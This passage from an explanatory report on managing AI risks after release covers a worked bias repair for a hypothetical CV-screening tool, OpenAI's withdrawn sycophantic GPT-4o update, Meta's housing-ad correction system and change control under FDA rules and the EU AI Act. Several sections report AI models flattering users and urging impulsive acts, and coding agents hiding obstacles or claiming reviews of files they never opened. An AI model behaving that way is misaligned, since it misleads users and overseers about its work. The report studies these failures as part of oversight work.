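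The researchers set out their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He had worked with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak wrote that he had heard he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The three feared that what the company said about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

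The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets but may be unable to explain them without revealing more. It could also use a confidentiality rule against people who have become inconvenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

The dismissals could make other staff more guarded with outside evaluators, even if every dismissal was justified. A researcher who has to talk to an evaluator now knows that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved such conversations, but not what those colleagues were allowed to say. The cautious response is to say less, and evaluators may then learn less, because they depend on staff to tell them what the documents leave out.

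A company that invites an outside evaluator can help both sides by putting in writing what its staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among risk governance practices, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU rules are less help to someone who objects to a harmful but lawful product.

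EU data protection law has a stronger safeguard for data protection officers, whom an organisation may not dismiss or penalise for doing their job. The ethics specialist at the invented provider has no such protection, so the company would have to create it. It could require the board to approve her dismissal, and have someone outside the product's management check whether she had recently held a release. She could still be dismissed for mishandling secrets or doing poor work, but a product manager could not arrange her dismissal within days of her holding a release.

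## Turning findings into design changes

An owner who can order a repair must first find out what needs repairing. When an alarm shows that a CV-screening tool selects fewer older applicants, the cause may lie with the applicants, the model, the cut-off or the recruiters, and addressing the wrong cause leaves the harm in place. Rao and colleagues expect monitoring findings to improve both a system's design and the tests before release. Turning a finding into these improvements takes eight steps: contain the harm, reproduce it, find its cause, choose a control, test the control, release it gradually, check that the harm has fallen, and add the case to future tests.

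### One bias alarm, step by step

Pooled data from six employers triggered the hypothetical provider's alarm. In one month, the tool placed 40% of the 1,600 applicants under 50 above the cutoff, but only 30% (120) of the 400 older applicants. The rate for older applicants had been 34% some months earlier.

The provider limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. It asks recruiters to read every CV that scored up to ten points below the cut-off, without seeing the score. This helps whatever the cause is, and nobody has to tell the recruiters who is over 50. If there are 300 such CVs a month, the reading takes about 25 hours. The review misses anyone whom the tool scored much too low, so it is only a stopgap. Restoring the previous version would take less work, but it would not help if employers had caused the problem by raising their cut-offs.

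Next, the engineers rescore the same CVs with the same version and settings. If 120 older applicants score above the line again, the result is stable enough to study. If the number varies between 112 and 127 from run to run, the tool is scoring the same CVs inconsistently, which is itself a fault.

To find the cause, they change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | How to test it | Fix it would call for |
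|---|---|---|
| Different people now apply | Score applications from three months ago with today's tool | Check whether the tool suits the new applicants, and whether job adverts put off qualified older people |
| The provider updated the scoring model | Score this month's CVs with the previous model | Repair the model or restore the old one |
| Two employers raised their cut-off from 55 to 60 | Apply the old cut-offs to this month's scores | Lower the cut-offs, and show employers the effect on each group before they change them |
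| Recruiters now mark computer skills as essential for warehouse jobs | Score this month's CVs with the old vacancy settings | Ask recruiters for a reason before they mark a skill as essential |

Restoring the old cut-offs would let 4 more older applicants pass, restoring the old vacancy settings would add 2, and restoring the previous scoring model would add 14. Restoring all three would add 18 rather than 20, because two applicants would pass with either of two changes and are counted twice in the separate figures. The total would then be 138 people, or 34.5%. This is almost the earlier rate, so a change in the applicants explains very little of the drop.

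The fall from 34% to 30% was small enough to be due to chance, because the provider was comparing two different sets of applicants. The reruns use the same people each time, so chance differences in who applied cannot explain the 14.

The engineers have located the fault but don't yet know its cause. They read the 14 CVs and find that 11 mention a forklift licence only under a job that ended more than ten years ago. The updated model gives little weight to skills listed only under jobs that old. Somebody had added this rule for office software skills, which do go out of date. To confirm the cause, the engineers copy the licence to the top of each of the 11 CVs and change nothing else. All 11 now score above the line. The other three cases remain unexplained and stay in the risk register.

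The provider decides to change the rule so that a licence counts as current unless it has expired. It tests the change on new CVs, because a fix will nearly always work on the 11 cases that prompted it. It includes expired licences in the test, in case the tool now accepts those too, and compares results across other groups of applicants as well as age groups.

The provider checks whether the change needs new regulatory approval, then releases the repair to the six employers first. A gradual release limits the damage if the repair is bad, but it also leaves few applicants for judging the effect. The provider therefore scores each application with both versions for a month and uses only the new score. The new version moves 12 of 400 older applicants above the cutoff and 2 below it.

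The net gain is 10 people, or 2.5 percentage points. If the provider had compared different people in two separate months, the standard error would have been about 3.3 points, and the provider could not have distinguished the gain from chance. With both scores for the same people, the test depends only on the 14 whose results changed, of whom 12 improved and 2 got worse. If the repair made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur slightly more than 1% of the time.

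The older group's rate is now 32.5% and the ratio is about 0.81, just high enough to stop the alarm. If the older group had the younger group's rate, 30 more older applicants would be above the line, down from 40 before the repair. Because the ratio doesn't account for qualifications, someone outside the recruitment team also rereads a sample of rejected CVs.

The faulty rule had been in use for two months when the alarm went off. If all fifty employers are alike, it kept about 180 older applicants below the cutoff. The employers still have these applicants' CVs and can offer to review them again.

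Finally, the provider adds 50 pairs of CVs to the tests for every future release. The CVs in each pair differ only in where the licence appears and must get the same score. The old test CVs all listed skills at the top, so nobody noticed the fault before release. The owner can close the action on the licence rule, but the entry for older applicants stays open because most of the gap remains.

### Why safer design comes first

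The provider could have dealt with the licence rule in two other ways. It could have added a protective measure by keeping every CV with an old licence on the list until a recruiter had opened it. Or it could have provided information by telling recruiters in the user guide that scores may undervalue old licences. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German association for electrical engineering, ranks safer design first, protective measures second, and information and training last.

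The controls are in this order because of how much each depends on people remembering to do something. The licence rule affected about 90 applicants a month across the fifty employers. Changing the rule covers all of them, even where the recruiter is new or in a hurry. If recruiters judged nine out of ten flagged CVs correctly, the protective mechanism would leave about 9 people a month below the line. If only half the recruiters remembered the note in the guide, about 45 would remain.

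VDE attributes this order to the draft European standard on risk management and says Article 9 of the AI Act sets no such order, although the Act does reserve added controls for risks that design cannot eliminate. Following the order is not enough on its own. CEN-CENELEC's draft also has separate clauses on verifying that each control works and on whether the controls are complete.

A provider can have good reasons to depart from this order of preference. For example, removing all dates from CVs would be a design change that stops the model from penalising old experience. But the tool could then no longer detect an expired forklift licence, and somebody in the warehouse could get hurt. Having a recruiter check the dates would be the better control.

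A lower control can also serve temporarily while the engineers work on a higher one, as the extra reading did in the first weeks after the alarm. It risks becoming permanent because the alarm has stopped and the engineers have moved on. Setting a date by which it must end or be approved again makes this less likely.

### When a warning only moves the burden

A warning works best when it identifies a specific problem that the reader can check quickly. The message "no dates found for this job" might appear on 40 of the logistics firm's 4,000 CVs a year, and checking those would take a little over three hours. A general notice that the tool can make mistakes applies to all 4,000. To act on it, recruiters would have to read every CV, which the firm bought the tool to avoid. They will probably ignore the notice, and the provider can then blame them when something goes wrong.

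Human review is a sound control if the reviewer can add something the tool can't. For example, a recruiter can phone an applicant to ask whether a licence is still valid. The reviewer also needs enough time and the power to change the result, and the provider should test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

VDE expects effective human oversight to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and gives a stop mechanism as an example of how people can intervene. But a stop button does little for a recruiter who sees a plausible score and has no reason to doubt it. Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed an opinion would reduce the bias more.

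A provider also can't assume that people will follow the instructions. Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use that can result from predictable human behaviour, and CEN-CENELEC's draft adds that such misuse can be unintentional. A tired recruiter who trusts the ranking without reading the CVs seems a fair example. If the provider's only control is a sentence in the guide telling recruiters to read every CV, it is relying on them to do something it could have predicted they would not do.

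Sometimes the burden of a fix falls on the applicant. For example, the provider could publish a CV template that the tool reads reliably and leave applicants to use it. This would cost the provider almost nothing, but applicants who hadn't heard of the template would keep losing interviews. Rao and colleagues include the question of how to reduce the burden of monitoring on users in their list of open questions in the field.

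### GPT-4o and the update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened.

The first, OpenAI's short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that the company had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users then. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explains the training and the decision to launch.

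OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined separate changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

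An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

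Most of OpenAI's tests before launch looked good. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

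Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good figures, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test probably could not have caught the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A much larger test would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

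The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI made the prompt change as a partial remedy before it had a full explanation of the cause, much as the provider of the CV tool started with extra reading.

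OpenAI then announced changes to its release rules:

- problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good;
- the launch process includes tests for sycophancy;
- some updates go first to users who volunteer for an early "alpha" test;
- hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision;
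- the company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it deals with the decision that went wrong. A new sycophancy test will catch sycophancy, but the next problem may be one nobody has a test for, and the testers' unease could again be the only sign of it.

The first account also included a promise to give users more control, including a choice of default personalities. Offering this choice seems a weaker safeguard than better training, because the people harmed by flattery may be the ones who choose the flattering personality.

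Software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first account as thin but compared the second to a good report on a technical outage. In the second, OpenAI is unusually frank about its own decision. Neither account gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was or how far sycophancy fell afterwards. Restoring the old version presumably returned sycophancy to its earlier level, which had already worried OpenAI.

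### Codex and a fix outside the model

Changing the instructions can also be a lasting fix. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model that can't find a file it needs may work around the problem and not mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

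OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions change the product around the model without changing the model itself.

A company can write new instructions in a day, test them and withdraw them if they cause trouble, whereas retraining takes longer and may disturb other behaviour, as it did with GPT-4o. But the fix protects only people who use the model through Codex. Another company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 has to know about the problem and write its own instructions. Similarly, if the provider of the CV tool instructed its rented language model to report any part of a CV that the model could not read, that would help only its own customers.

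A fix of this kind needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's reports about itself. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built one by comparing agents' final reports with records of their actions. They asked 12 coding agents to review collections of code or text in five scenarios. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user, so more than half of all runs ended with an incomplete review that the user had no reason to doubt. Runs with these misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

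### Meta's correction for housing adverts

Some products correct themselves while they run. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built such a system after a lawsuit. The US Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, summarises the complaint of 21 June 2022, which alleged that Meta's algorithms decided who saw housing adverts partly by characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race, sex and religion. Even if an advertiser wanted to reach everyone in a city, the algorithms could show the advert mostly to one group.

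The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. The changes to the product were far more important. Meta stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing adverts and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which it launched in January 2023. According to Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023), Meta planned to extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

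The system compares the people who were eligible to see each advert under the advertiser's choices with those who saw it. The aim is to make the second group more like the first in sex and estimated race or ethnicity, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains. Meta estimates race from surnames and census data about where people live, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Once enough people have seen an advert, the system measures the difference between the groups and changes how strongly the advert competes for the next viewers. It repeats this throughout the campaign.

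For example, if women make up half the eligible audience but account for 62% of the times the advert appears, the variance is 12 percentage points. The system then tries to show the advert to more men. Removing the Special Ad Audience tool was a design change, but the Variance Reduction System is a protective mechanism, because it counteracts the algorithms that skew the audience without removing them.

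In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets for the end of that year. The variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the adverts by sex, and for 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta could therefore meet the target even if nearly one advert in five had a larger racial variance. That may be a realistic limit for adverts with small audiences, but it means some people looking for a flat would not benefit from the change.

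Meta and the Justice Department chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to verify the results, and Marketing Dive reports that the court would decide any disputes. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last in December 2024. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists the reports' dates but does not summarise their findings. The department said court oversight under the agreement would run until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta has had no duty under the settlement since then to show an outside reviewer that the system still works.

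The targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, while the complaint also concerned religion, disability, family status and national origin. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection: the settlement counts how often an advert appears, not how many different people see it. If a housing advert reaches 1,000 men once each and 500 women twice each, the counts are equal, but half as many women have seen it. The settlement also lets Meta reduce a disparity by showing an advert less to the group that was seeing it more, without helping anyone find a home.

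Imana and colleagues then ran real adverts to test the system. It reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative they designed reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Meta's system therefore improved on the settlement's measure, but that measure did not capture some of the harm.

### When a product learns from its own effects

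Providers often repair a product by retraining it on recent data. This is risky if the product has influenced those data. Suppose a hospital's model correctly identifies patients who have a 40% chance of dying without early treatment. It warns staff, who treat these patients early, and only 20% die. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model will estimate such patients' risk at 20%, because the early treatment lowered the death rate in the records. If warnings are set to start at a 30% risk, the new model will no longer warn staff about these patients, and 40% may die again.

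Vaid and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023) simulated how doctors' use of predictive models affects the models' accuracy, using data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston. They assumed that doctors acted on some of the predictions and that this prevented some deaths. After one round of retraining, models that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of their specificity, which is the share of survivors they correctly predict will survive. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using another model to prevent kidney injury. When a hospital introduced both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

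These results come from a simulation, and the wide ranges reflect different assumptions about how often doctors follow a prediction and how well the treatment works. A hospital rarely knows either figure in advance. The second result should still concern any organisation that checks its products one at a time, because one model's success can make another perform worse.

Later work by van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Patterns*, 2025) shows that a model can predict well after release because the harm it does makes its predictions come true. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom the model expects to do badly, those patients do badly. A team that watched only accuracy would leave such a model in use. In 2026, Rao and colleagues still listed capturing feedback loops between people and AI as a challenge.

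The CV tool has the same problem, because the firm never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. If the provider retrained the repaired tool on past hiring decisions, the roughly 180 older applicants whom the faulty licence rule excluded would count as examples of people not to interview. The new model could learn the old fault from those records, even though the engineers had removed the rule.

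To prevent this, the provider should mark decisions made while a known fault was active and leave them out of the training data. The provider also needs outcomes that the tool did not determine, such as those from the firm's monthly interviews with randomly chosen applicants below the line. These are few, so they are more useful for testing a retrained model than for training it. The pairs of CVs from the licence case also help, because their correct result does not depend on past decisions.

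### When only the warning sign goes away

The provider could have stopped its age alarm in an afternoon by adding a few points to every older applicant's score until 160 of the 400 were above the line, which would bring the ratio to exactly 1.0. But the tool would still undervalue old licences, and the change could cause legal trouble. Some of the 11 applicants would remain below the line while others took the extra places. Younger people who had earned a licence at 20 and not mentioned it since would also keep losing interviews, and comparing age groups would not reveal this.

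The same can happen when no one intends to hide a problem. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more of the files when they could split the work among subagents, but their reports were still misleading. A company that used the share of unopened files as its indicator would record an improvement, even though its customers still couldn't tell a complete review from an incomplete one.

The best protection is to judge a repair by a measure it was not designed to improve. If the provider adjusts the tool to improve the selection ratio, it should judge the result by rereading rejected CVs. If it adds a complaints form and then sees fewer angry emails, it should phone some of the people who never wrote. Someone other than the repair's designer should choose this measure, because the designer will tend to pick one that they expect the repair to improve.

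## Which changes need fresh approval

The faulty licence rule kept about 90 older applicants a month below the cutoff across the fifty employers. If the invented provider had had to wait three months for approval to repair it, about 270 more people would have been affected. But the repair also changed the tool after the provider had tested it for release. Some of the earlier test results no longer hold, and until someone works out which, the repair could have made something else worse without anyone noticing.

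Change control is the procedure for working this out. It distinguishes three kinds of change:

- A routine change leaves the product's risks as they were, such as a corrected spelling on the recruiter's screen.
- A planned change may alter the risks, but the provider described it, limited it and chose the tests for it when it first assessed the product.
- A substantial modification affects the product's compliance or its purpose in a way that nobody assessed beforehand, so the product needs a new assessment.

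A provider often has to test a change before it knows how much approval the change needs, because the size of an edit is a poor guide. A one-line change to a language model's instructions can alter thousands of scores, and a complete rewrite of a storage system may not alter any.

### Advance plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review certain future changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can later make them without applying again. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Agency staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025),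 that these plans are optional.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

The December 2024 version, which the current one replaced, has the same three parts. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript, describes what FDA wanted in them. A plan should contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test. It should state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The test data have to stay separate from the training data.

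The protocol also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, because small declines can add up. Suppose a plan for the CV tool lets the error rate for older applicants rise by up to one percentage point compared with the previous version. Eight updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 10% to 18%. If the plan also allowed a rise of no more than one point above the original, the second such update would fail.

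If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not introduce the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep testing until a bad change passed by chance. A bad change with a 10% chance of passing one test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

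A device changed under a plan must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, as will most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. Users need to know that updates may change how the device performs.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, about one in six, had predetermined change control plans. Of those 28, 15 were radiology devices and 17 came from US manufacturers.

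The 2024 guidance gives three types of change suitable for a plan: better measured performance after retraining, new sources or types of input, and some changes in use, such as use for a particular subgroup of the approved patient population. A plan could in principle cover a device that updates itself, but according to Healthcare Dive, FDA had not authorised any by November 2024. *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 authorised devices by June 2026, describes marketed devices as generally locked, meaning that they change only through controlled updates.

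One plan in use covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to the software. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in retraining. It also had to perform at least as well as the previous version in subgroups of patients.

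### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no separate approval for an advance plan, but its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned in the initial conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the rules. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The changed system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

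The Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, from which the concept comes, lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for anything the change did not affect. It also lets them treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance.

Under Article 43(4), changes in the behaviour of a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The invented CV tool doesn't learn by itself, so its provider would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

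Those words are vague enough that a provider could write that it will "improve the model from time to time" and later claim to have foreseen almost anything. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. CERRE notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how much to include in the first assessment. It seems safest to follow the American practice and count a change as planned only if the documentation names it, limits it and sets a test that it can fail.

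The Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's planned guidance. The guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026 and do not seem to have appeared since. CERRE wants them to list changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical software already does for changes in its field.

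Under Article 43(2) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat the assessment and sign a new declaration of conformity, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval before releasing the new version.

### How an employer becomes the provider

An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for the modified system. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then need its own risk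 management, documentation and conformity assessment.

The original provider must supply information and reasonable technical access, but the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the original provider about the change. The provider could then keep sending updates to a customer whose product has changed since the provider tested it, so the contract should require the retailer to give notice of changes.

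### Five changes to the CV tool

The provider can keep an old test result if nothing that produced it has changed. The table applies this rule to five changes to the invented tool.

| Change | Earlier evidence that survives | Tests to repeat | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits the prompt for the rented language model | Tests of the scoring model, data deletion and security | Extraction with the old and new prompts, and scores wherever the extract differs | Product manager |
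| An employer moves the cut-off | Tests of extraction and of the scores themselves | Selection rates for each group, and a rereading of CVs between the old and new cut-offs | The employer's recruitment manager within an advance plan, otherwise the product manager |
| The provider retrains the scoring model on newer applications | Tests of extraction, data deletion and the upload page | Accuracy, all group comparisons, the CV pairs from earlier repairs, and every employer's cut-off | Product manager, after a written opinion from the ethics specialist |
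| The supplier replaces the language model | Tests of the scoring model on correct extracts | Extraction, complete runs from CV to score, security, and the supplier's handling of CVs | Product manager, after legal and privacy staff have checked the new terms |
| The logistics firm uses the tool in Portugal | Tests of data deletion and basic security | Nearly everything else, on Portuguese CVs and under Portuguese law | Senior executive |

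If any of these changes turns out to be a substantial modification, the senior executive also signs the new declaration of conformity.

**The edited prompt.** Long work histories run off the recruiter's screen, so an engineer tells the language model to list at most five jobs. The provider runs its 500 test CVs with both prompts. The extracts differ for 30 people, all of whom have had more than five jobs, and 12 of them now score lower. Many are agency workers. The other 470 extracts are identical, so those scores cannot have changed. (A language model may give slightly different answers each time, so the provider should also run the old prompt twice to see how much varies anyway.)

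The engineer can solve the same problem by extracting every job and showing only the first five on screen. This doesn't change any scores, so the edit is routine. The first version would need a decision about agency workers, and possibly a new assessment if the provider went ahead.

Moving the cut-off is quick to test because the provider already has the scores. After the licence repair, 40% of applicants under 50 and 32.5% of older ones are above the cut-off of 55, a ratio of 0.81. Suppose a cut-off of 60 would let through 34% and 26%, a ratio of 0.76, and a cut-off of 50 would let through 46% and 39%, a ratio of 0.85. Raising the cut-off would then widen the relative age gap without any change to the software. CERRE treats an employer's adjustment of the cut-off through the provider's own settings as an unclear case, so the provider should decide beforehand whether it needs fresh approval.

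CERRE also lists routine retraining among the unclear cases, because performance may shift between demographic groups. Retraining can also change what a score means. If the new model gives everyone about four points more, a cut-off of 55 lets through people who would previously have scored 51. Each employer then has to set a new cut-off.

CERRE describes the same problem in a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before an operation and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. The first system's provider improves its estimates for elderly patients, following a plan set in advance. The second system is unchanged, but it now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, so its alerts may get worse. Under a strict reading, perhaps neither provider has made a substantial modification. The hospital therefore needs to test the two systems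 together whenever either is updated.

The nightly check of 500 CVs is good at revealing that the supplier has replaced the language model, but it is too small to approve the new one. Even if the new model makes no serious mistakes on those CVs, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 0.6%, or 24 CVs a year at the logistics firm. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the provider needs to test about 3,000 CVs without a serious mistake.

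The provider can collect this evidence by running the new model in the background while only the old model's results count. A trial in which some real applicants get the new scores is riskier. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a trial counts as development or as use of the modified system, and use could require a new assessment first.

Six months' notice from the supplier is enough for a background trial only if the provider starts promptly. Once the supplier retires the old model, the provider can't roll back to it, even if that was the plan. The simpler program the provider keeps as a substitute must therefore pass the same tests before the retirement date.

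It is debatable whether the provider can plan for this change, because nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. The first assessment could still specify the task, the inputs, the outputs and the tests that any replacement must pass. A model that also judged applicants' personalities would fall outside such a plan.

Using the tool in **a new country**, Portugal, makes more evidence obsolete than any of the other four changes, even though the software stays the same. The scoring model was trained on careers in another country and may not recognise a Portuguese forklift certificate. CV layouts differ, and the groups at risk of discrimination may too.

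The legal answer depends on the tool's intended purpose, which under the Act includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the instructions limit the tool to other countries, the firm is using it outside its assessed purpose and might become a provider itself. CERRE finds the threshold unclear when a use expands within one listed purpose, such as recruitment. Because so little of the evidence still applies, the provider would be wise to treat the expansion as a substantial modification, however the law classifies it.

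### An advance plan for the cut-off

A short plan for the CV tool's cut-off could look like this.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | An employer may choose any cut-off from 50 to 55, and change it at most once a month |
| Subgroup tests | On the last six months of scores, the ratio of selection rates must be no lower than at 55 for older applicants, for women and for applicants with gaps in their CVs |
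| Approval | The employer's recruitment manager signs after the provider's data staff have sent the results |
| Stopping rule | The change ends if a group's ratio in any month is more than 0.02 below what a cut-off of 55 would have given the same applicants, or if recruiters miss more than 5 of 20 planted errors |
| Rollback | The employer returns to 55 within one working day, and applicants already above the line stay there |
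| Expiry | The plan ends when the provider changes either model or the tool enters a new country |

The upper limit is 55 because a higher cut-off would widen a gap that is already too large. The lower limit is 50 because a lower cut-off gives recruiters more CVs to read, and nobody has tested whether they would still read carefully below 50. Based on the figures above, a cut-off of 50 adds about 20 CVs a month at each employer, which take less than two hours to read. The settings page should enforce the range so that an employer cannot leave it by accident.

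Comparing two cut-offs for the same applicants removes most of the noise that would affect a simpler stopping rule, one that ended the change whenever the ratio for older applicants fell below 0.8. The true ratio at 55 is only about 0.81, so with 400 older applicants a month, chance alone would push the measured ratio below 0.8 in about four months out of ten.

### When providers approve their own changes

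One objection to advance plans is that the company that wants an update also tests it and decides whether it passed. The FDA reviews the plan first, but the provider of a recruitment tool in the EU could write the plan, approve it in its own conformity assessment and then approve every change under it.

A plan can also let a bad update through if its tests miss the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations and its A/B test both favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so it would have passed under a plan based on those tests. A newer problem arises when a company uses one language model to judge which version of another is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation before they make a change chosen this way under a plan. It acknowledges that the evidence is early and that the proposal needs testing.

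Supporters reply that case-by-case approval delays corrections, and some evidence supports this. DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that staff cuts at FDA in 2025 delayed product reviews. In the EU, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes, even when patients and equipment do, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would introduce advance plans for medical devices, but these would help only with changes a manufacturer can predict when it applies.

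The argument from delay is strong for a repair like the licence rule, where people lose out every week it is delayed. It is much weaker for an update that makes the tool cheaper to run or easier to sell, because applicants lose little by waiting a month for it. Even an urgent repair can often wait a little if the provider contains the harm first.

Advance plans therefore seem worth having if someone outside the product team holds the test data and runs the tests. A small provider could pay an outside reviewer to keep 3,000 test CVs that its engineers never see. The provider should also log every change it tries under the plan, including those that fail, and let regulators and customers inspect the log. If none of thirty logged changes failed, the tests are probably too easy.
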